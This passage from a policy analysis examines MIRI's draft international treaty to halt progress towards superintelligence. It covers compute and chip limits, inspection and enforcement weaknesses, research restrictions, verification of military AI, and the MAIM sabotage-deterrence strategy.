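Staff can report a violation only if a rule defines it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made the most detailed attempt to define violations for AI, in the draft treaty with the lowest of the training limits compared earlier. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out its fifteen articles with commentary. They want to halt progress towards *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to build it safely. They think this could take decades. They believe even a 10% risk of human extinction would justify the halt, but acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to agree to one.

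### What states would have to limit and register

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training | Above 10²² FLOP | The state reports it first and inspectors must approve it |
| Small training runs | Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The state registers them and keeps them in a monitored site |

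The 16-chip limit makes the training limits harder to evade. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. Using 8-bit numbers and running at half of peak speed, sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

For a run above 10²² FLOP, the state would hand over the training code and give a new international technical body supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques on an approved list.

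Each state would have 120 days to find its larger clusters and bring them into monitored sites. Big data centres could stay where they are, and owners would keep their chips. States would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

The draft's timetable runs past its 120-day deadline. Governments are expected to start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they have two years for the rest. A fully cooperative state could therefore miss the deadline by more than a year. During that time, its rivals would struggle to tell whether an unmonitored cluster had been overlooked or hidden.

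Scher and colleagues also sketch how the United States and China might work up to such a treaty. The two countries would first make joint declarations, such as a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential lists of their most consequential AI systems every year and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking chips only after that. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 would fit the second step.

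### If a rival always breaks its word

A common objection is that China would sign and then cheat, and Chinese officials could say the same of the United States. The draft treaty assumes that neither side will trust the other, and aims to make cheating easy to detect and give it serious consequences. Each country would run its own verification effort with its own intelligence services. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it collected, unfiltered. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers' families, although they would still have to get out of the country.

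One member of the drafting team has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would still be outside the system, and that the number would fall as chips wore out. At the chip speed the drafters assume, even 10,000 could reach the 10²⁴ limit in little more than a day. The drafters hope that the chips outside the system would be too few for a serious attempt at superintelligence, which would take much more than one run at the limit.

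The draft provides for *challenge inspections*, which are visits to a suspect site at another party's request. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. These searches could stop someone from removing chips, but not from wiping them.

A bigger weakness is that every challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft models the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop them, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The AI draft also lets the host reject individual inspectors. It limits each country to 20 visits a year, while the satellite search in the earlier example listed about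 2,000 suspect buildings.

If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make a state give up chips or call for sanctions. These decisions also need consensus. As a last resort, any party with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence may take *protective actions*, which range from computer sabotage to air strikes on data centres. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The drafters cite precedents including Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. They argue that stating the threat explicitly strengthens deterrence and allows the treaty to limit these actions, for example by banning the annexation of territory.

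A government could wrongly believe it had credible evidence, as several did about Iraq in early 2003. The council would review each protective action, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A government that had lost a data centre to a mistaken strike would probably break its promise not to retaliate.

A state could leave the treaty after a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its larger clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A small country might comply under pressure, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so after deciding that its supreme interests required leaving. The drafters mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut off the other's chips, but leave them out of the treaty.

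The treaty would be easiest to enforce among the governments that need it least, those whose leaders already share the drafters' fear of superintelligence. A leader who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has little to gain by secretly building it, so even a small chance of discovery should deter cheating. Leaders who think they can control it expect a huge benefit from building it, and they are also less likely to accept foreign inspectors.

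### Military and intelligence sites

The draft also covers armed forces and intelligence agencies, which would have to register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. But the technical body could adapt its checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security during visits. Scher and colleagues recognise that these agencies may not want any monitoring, and that other states may consider special treatment unfair. Under their draft, the council would work out a compromise with each agency.

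It is unclear how this flexibility fits with the training rules. If an American intelligence agency wanted to train a model above 10²² FLOP, a Chinese inspector would have to approve the run on site, and the technical body's staff would be entitled to see the data. The agency would almost certainly refuse if the data included intercepted messages. It would ask for an exemption or keep its training runs small.

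A small run could still be useful. At six operations per parameter for each token, 10²² FLOP is enough to train the first section's 500-billion-parameter model on another 3.3 billion tokens of text or code. State A's laboratory could do this in about 18 days on 16 H100s at 40% of peak speed, without having to register the chips or report the run. It would need to use one of the common methods that adjust only a small set of added parameters, because retraining the whole model takes more memory.

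The treaty also would not require the laboratory to test the model before soldiers used it. The technical body may test models from declared training runs, but the draft is mainly meant to stop the creation of more capable AI. State A could therefore break its promise to State B and still comply with the treaty.

### Why the limits differ by a factor of a thousand

Besides MIRI's draft, Koopmanschap and Barten found training limits in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. Some of them also limit processing speed. The table converts those speed limits into numbers of H100s, assuming each chip peaks at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

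| Proposal | Training banned above | Training monitored or licensed above | Speed banned above | Speed monitored or licensed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No limit given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No limit given | No limit given | No limit given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

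The plans seem to differ more in their training bans than they do overall. A cluster with a peak speed at the *Narrow Path* limit would take about eight years to reach that plan's training limit if it ran at 40% of peak, so the speed limit may matter more than the training limit. The two plans with a training limit of 10²⁷ also require licences from 10²⁵, which would give regulators a chance to stop a dangerous project well before the ban applied.

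Much of the remaining difference comes from how cautious each plan is. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. MIRI thinks setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low, so it chose a figure just below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed that run and others hundreds of times larger.

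The plans also have to allow for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over six years a developer could get from 10²⁴ FLOP what now takes 10²⁷. Better algorithms would make up the difference between MIRI's limit and the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 in only about one year. A lower limit therefore delays more capable AI, but it cannot hold AI at its present level unless research stops too.

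### Stopping research that needs few chips

Rules on chips would not stop most of that research. In 2025 Peter Barnett, one of the treaty's drafters, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading language models and estimated the computing power used to develop each. About two-thirds had needed less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide. The estimates are rough, and an idea that works on a small model may still need a large run to confirm it. But a single innovation can bring a large gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years' progress at the average rate.

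The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. The technical body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. Nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

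Each government would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. The United States and China could interview people who used to do restricted work, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Parts of this have precedents. Two resident government inspectors work at each American nuclear power plant, and from 1994 an international centre helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

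The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. Two large intelligence services could probably follow that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some training in the field. A state could recruit unknown graduates for a secret project, and the drafters concede that work on an entirely different kind of AI might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers. Watching people would also be less useful if AI systems did the research.

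The interviews have a more immediate flaw, because the draft lets the researcher's own government oversee them to prevent misconduct. With an official from their own government present, most people would presumably repeat what that government had already declared. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, designed their interview room to keep the home state's representatives from seeing what staff reported.

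The treaty could seriously harm science and personal freedom. Governments would monitor people's careers for years because of what those people knew, even if they had done nothing wrong. The boundary of banned research is still vague, and in an emergency the technical body could move it immediately for up to thirty days. A scientist who had found a cheaper way to train a small medical model might not know whether publishing it was a crime, and would probably not publish. The drafters also suggest that governments explore whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence could count as a crime against humanity.

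American courts have never settled how far the government can go to keep research secret. A 1946 law makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. In 1979 officials used it to try to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. They dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated free speech.

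Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and want the ban to be as narrow as possible. They answer critics who fear authoritarian government by arguing that superintelligence could give between one and ten people unrivalled power, which would be much worse. This comparison is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone else would be accepting certain harms for a speculative benefit. It also does little to reassure scientists in an authoritarian state, whose security service could cite a treaty when questioning them.

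### Models that already exist

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The drafters accept that no treaty can recall these copies. The treaty would ban only further training above 10²³ FLOP. Its definition of training also leaves out methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as better instructions, so a laboratory could improve an old model's performance without breaking the training limits. The technical body would watch for such gains and could tighten the limits in response, but the improved copies would remain in use.

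Checking what a running model is doing is harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. AI companies already screen requests for signs that a user wants to make a biological weapon, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive this screening is. Harack and colleagues list other options, including a registry of models and licences to run particular models. These might work on chips in a monitored data centre, but they would not affect a copy of a model on an unregistered server.

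The drafters therefore want the halt to begin before anyone trains a model that is dangerous just to run. In August 2025, it was not obvious to them that the models of the time could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. AI systems have taken on much more research work since then, so the treaty might now have to control how people use existing models as well.

### AI in weapons

The draft covers weapons in the field even less. The chips in a drone are far below the 16-chip limit, and the model they run may be small enough to train without permission.

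Harack and colleagues think five years of serious effort could make rules on data centres verifiable. For rules on AI in weapons, they think the same effort would raise their rating of verifiability only from "very limited" to "limited", because of technical limits and the political sensitivity of weapons.

The technical problem is that software can change after an inspection. An inspector might confirm on Monday that a drone's software waits for an operator's approval, and the army could install a different version on Tuesday. Inspectors can monitor a data centre continuously with cameras and power meters because it stays in one place, but nobody can attach foreign monitoring devices to thousands of drones and send them into battle. The political problem is that an inspector who learned how a drone recognises its targets would also learn how to hide from it. Harack and colleagues think interviews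 and other checks on staff expose even more secrets than hardware checks for the same level of assurance.

Emergency switches raise the same worry. A device that let other governments turn off a malfunctioning AI system would be a tempting target in a war, since an enemy who gained control of it could disable the system.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a more modest check in 2013. An army would keep a sealed record of every attack, including what the operator saw and did, and would promptly give an international body a hash of the record. If somebody later questioned an attack, the body could ask for that record and compare it with the hash. The army would not have to reveal anything about its other operations. This would make it hard to fake an operator's involvement afterwards. But the army could assign someone to press a button every few seconds without looking, and it could leave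 an attack out of the records if nobody else knew that an autonomous weapon had carried it out.

States could also apply the rules before a model is deployed. Developers train many military models in data centres, where verification is more promising, and Harack and colleagues argue that strict control of even one stage can be useful. Inspectors might, for example, confirm that a model had passed an agreed test before it left the data centre, though they still could not show that the same model was in a given drone.

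### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Some strategists would rely on threats, which need no treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that a state will not let a rival build superintelligence. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. On this argument, other states will disable the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has little reason to start one. The paper calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

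*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising, particularly if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage looked imminent. But it warns that sabotage could lead to military escalation and would probably slow AI progress without stopping it for good. Developers would also learn to protect their projects. If those projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of a missile attack would remain, which is a much more dangerous basis for stability.

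Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected in 2025 that MAIM depends on governments being able to observe one another's progress. A treaty faces partly the same problem. Sabotage is less demanding in some ways. A state needs to find only the projects large enough to threaten it, which probably need the biggest and most visible data centres, and it does not have to convince a council or the public. But the state also has to know how close a project is to success, which a satellite image of cooling towers does not show.

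A mistake would also cost more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. Intelligence agencies would raise the alarm in 60% of such cases, but also in 5% of harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance that the threat is real is

0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 39%

A government that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project about three times in five. Under a treaty, it could first ask for an explanation or an inspection, although MIRI's draft would let the accused power veto the inspection. Without a treaty, it would have to choose between sabotage and waiting for better intelligence.

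Fear of sabotage also gives states a reason to move their most advanced work underground or spread it across many sites, which would make it harder to find. And MAIM does nothing about State A's laboratory, because State B is unlikely to risk a war over a skipped safety test on a few racks of servers, even if it knows where the servers are.
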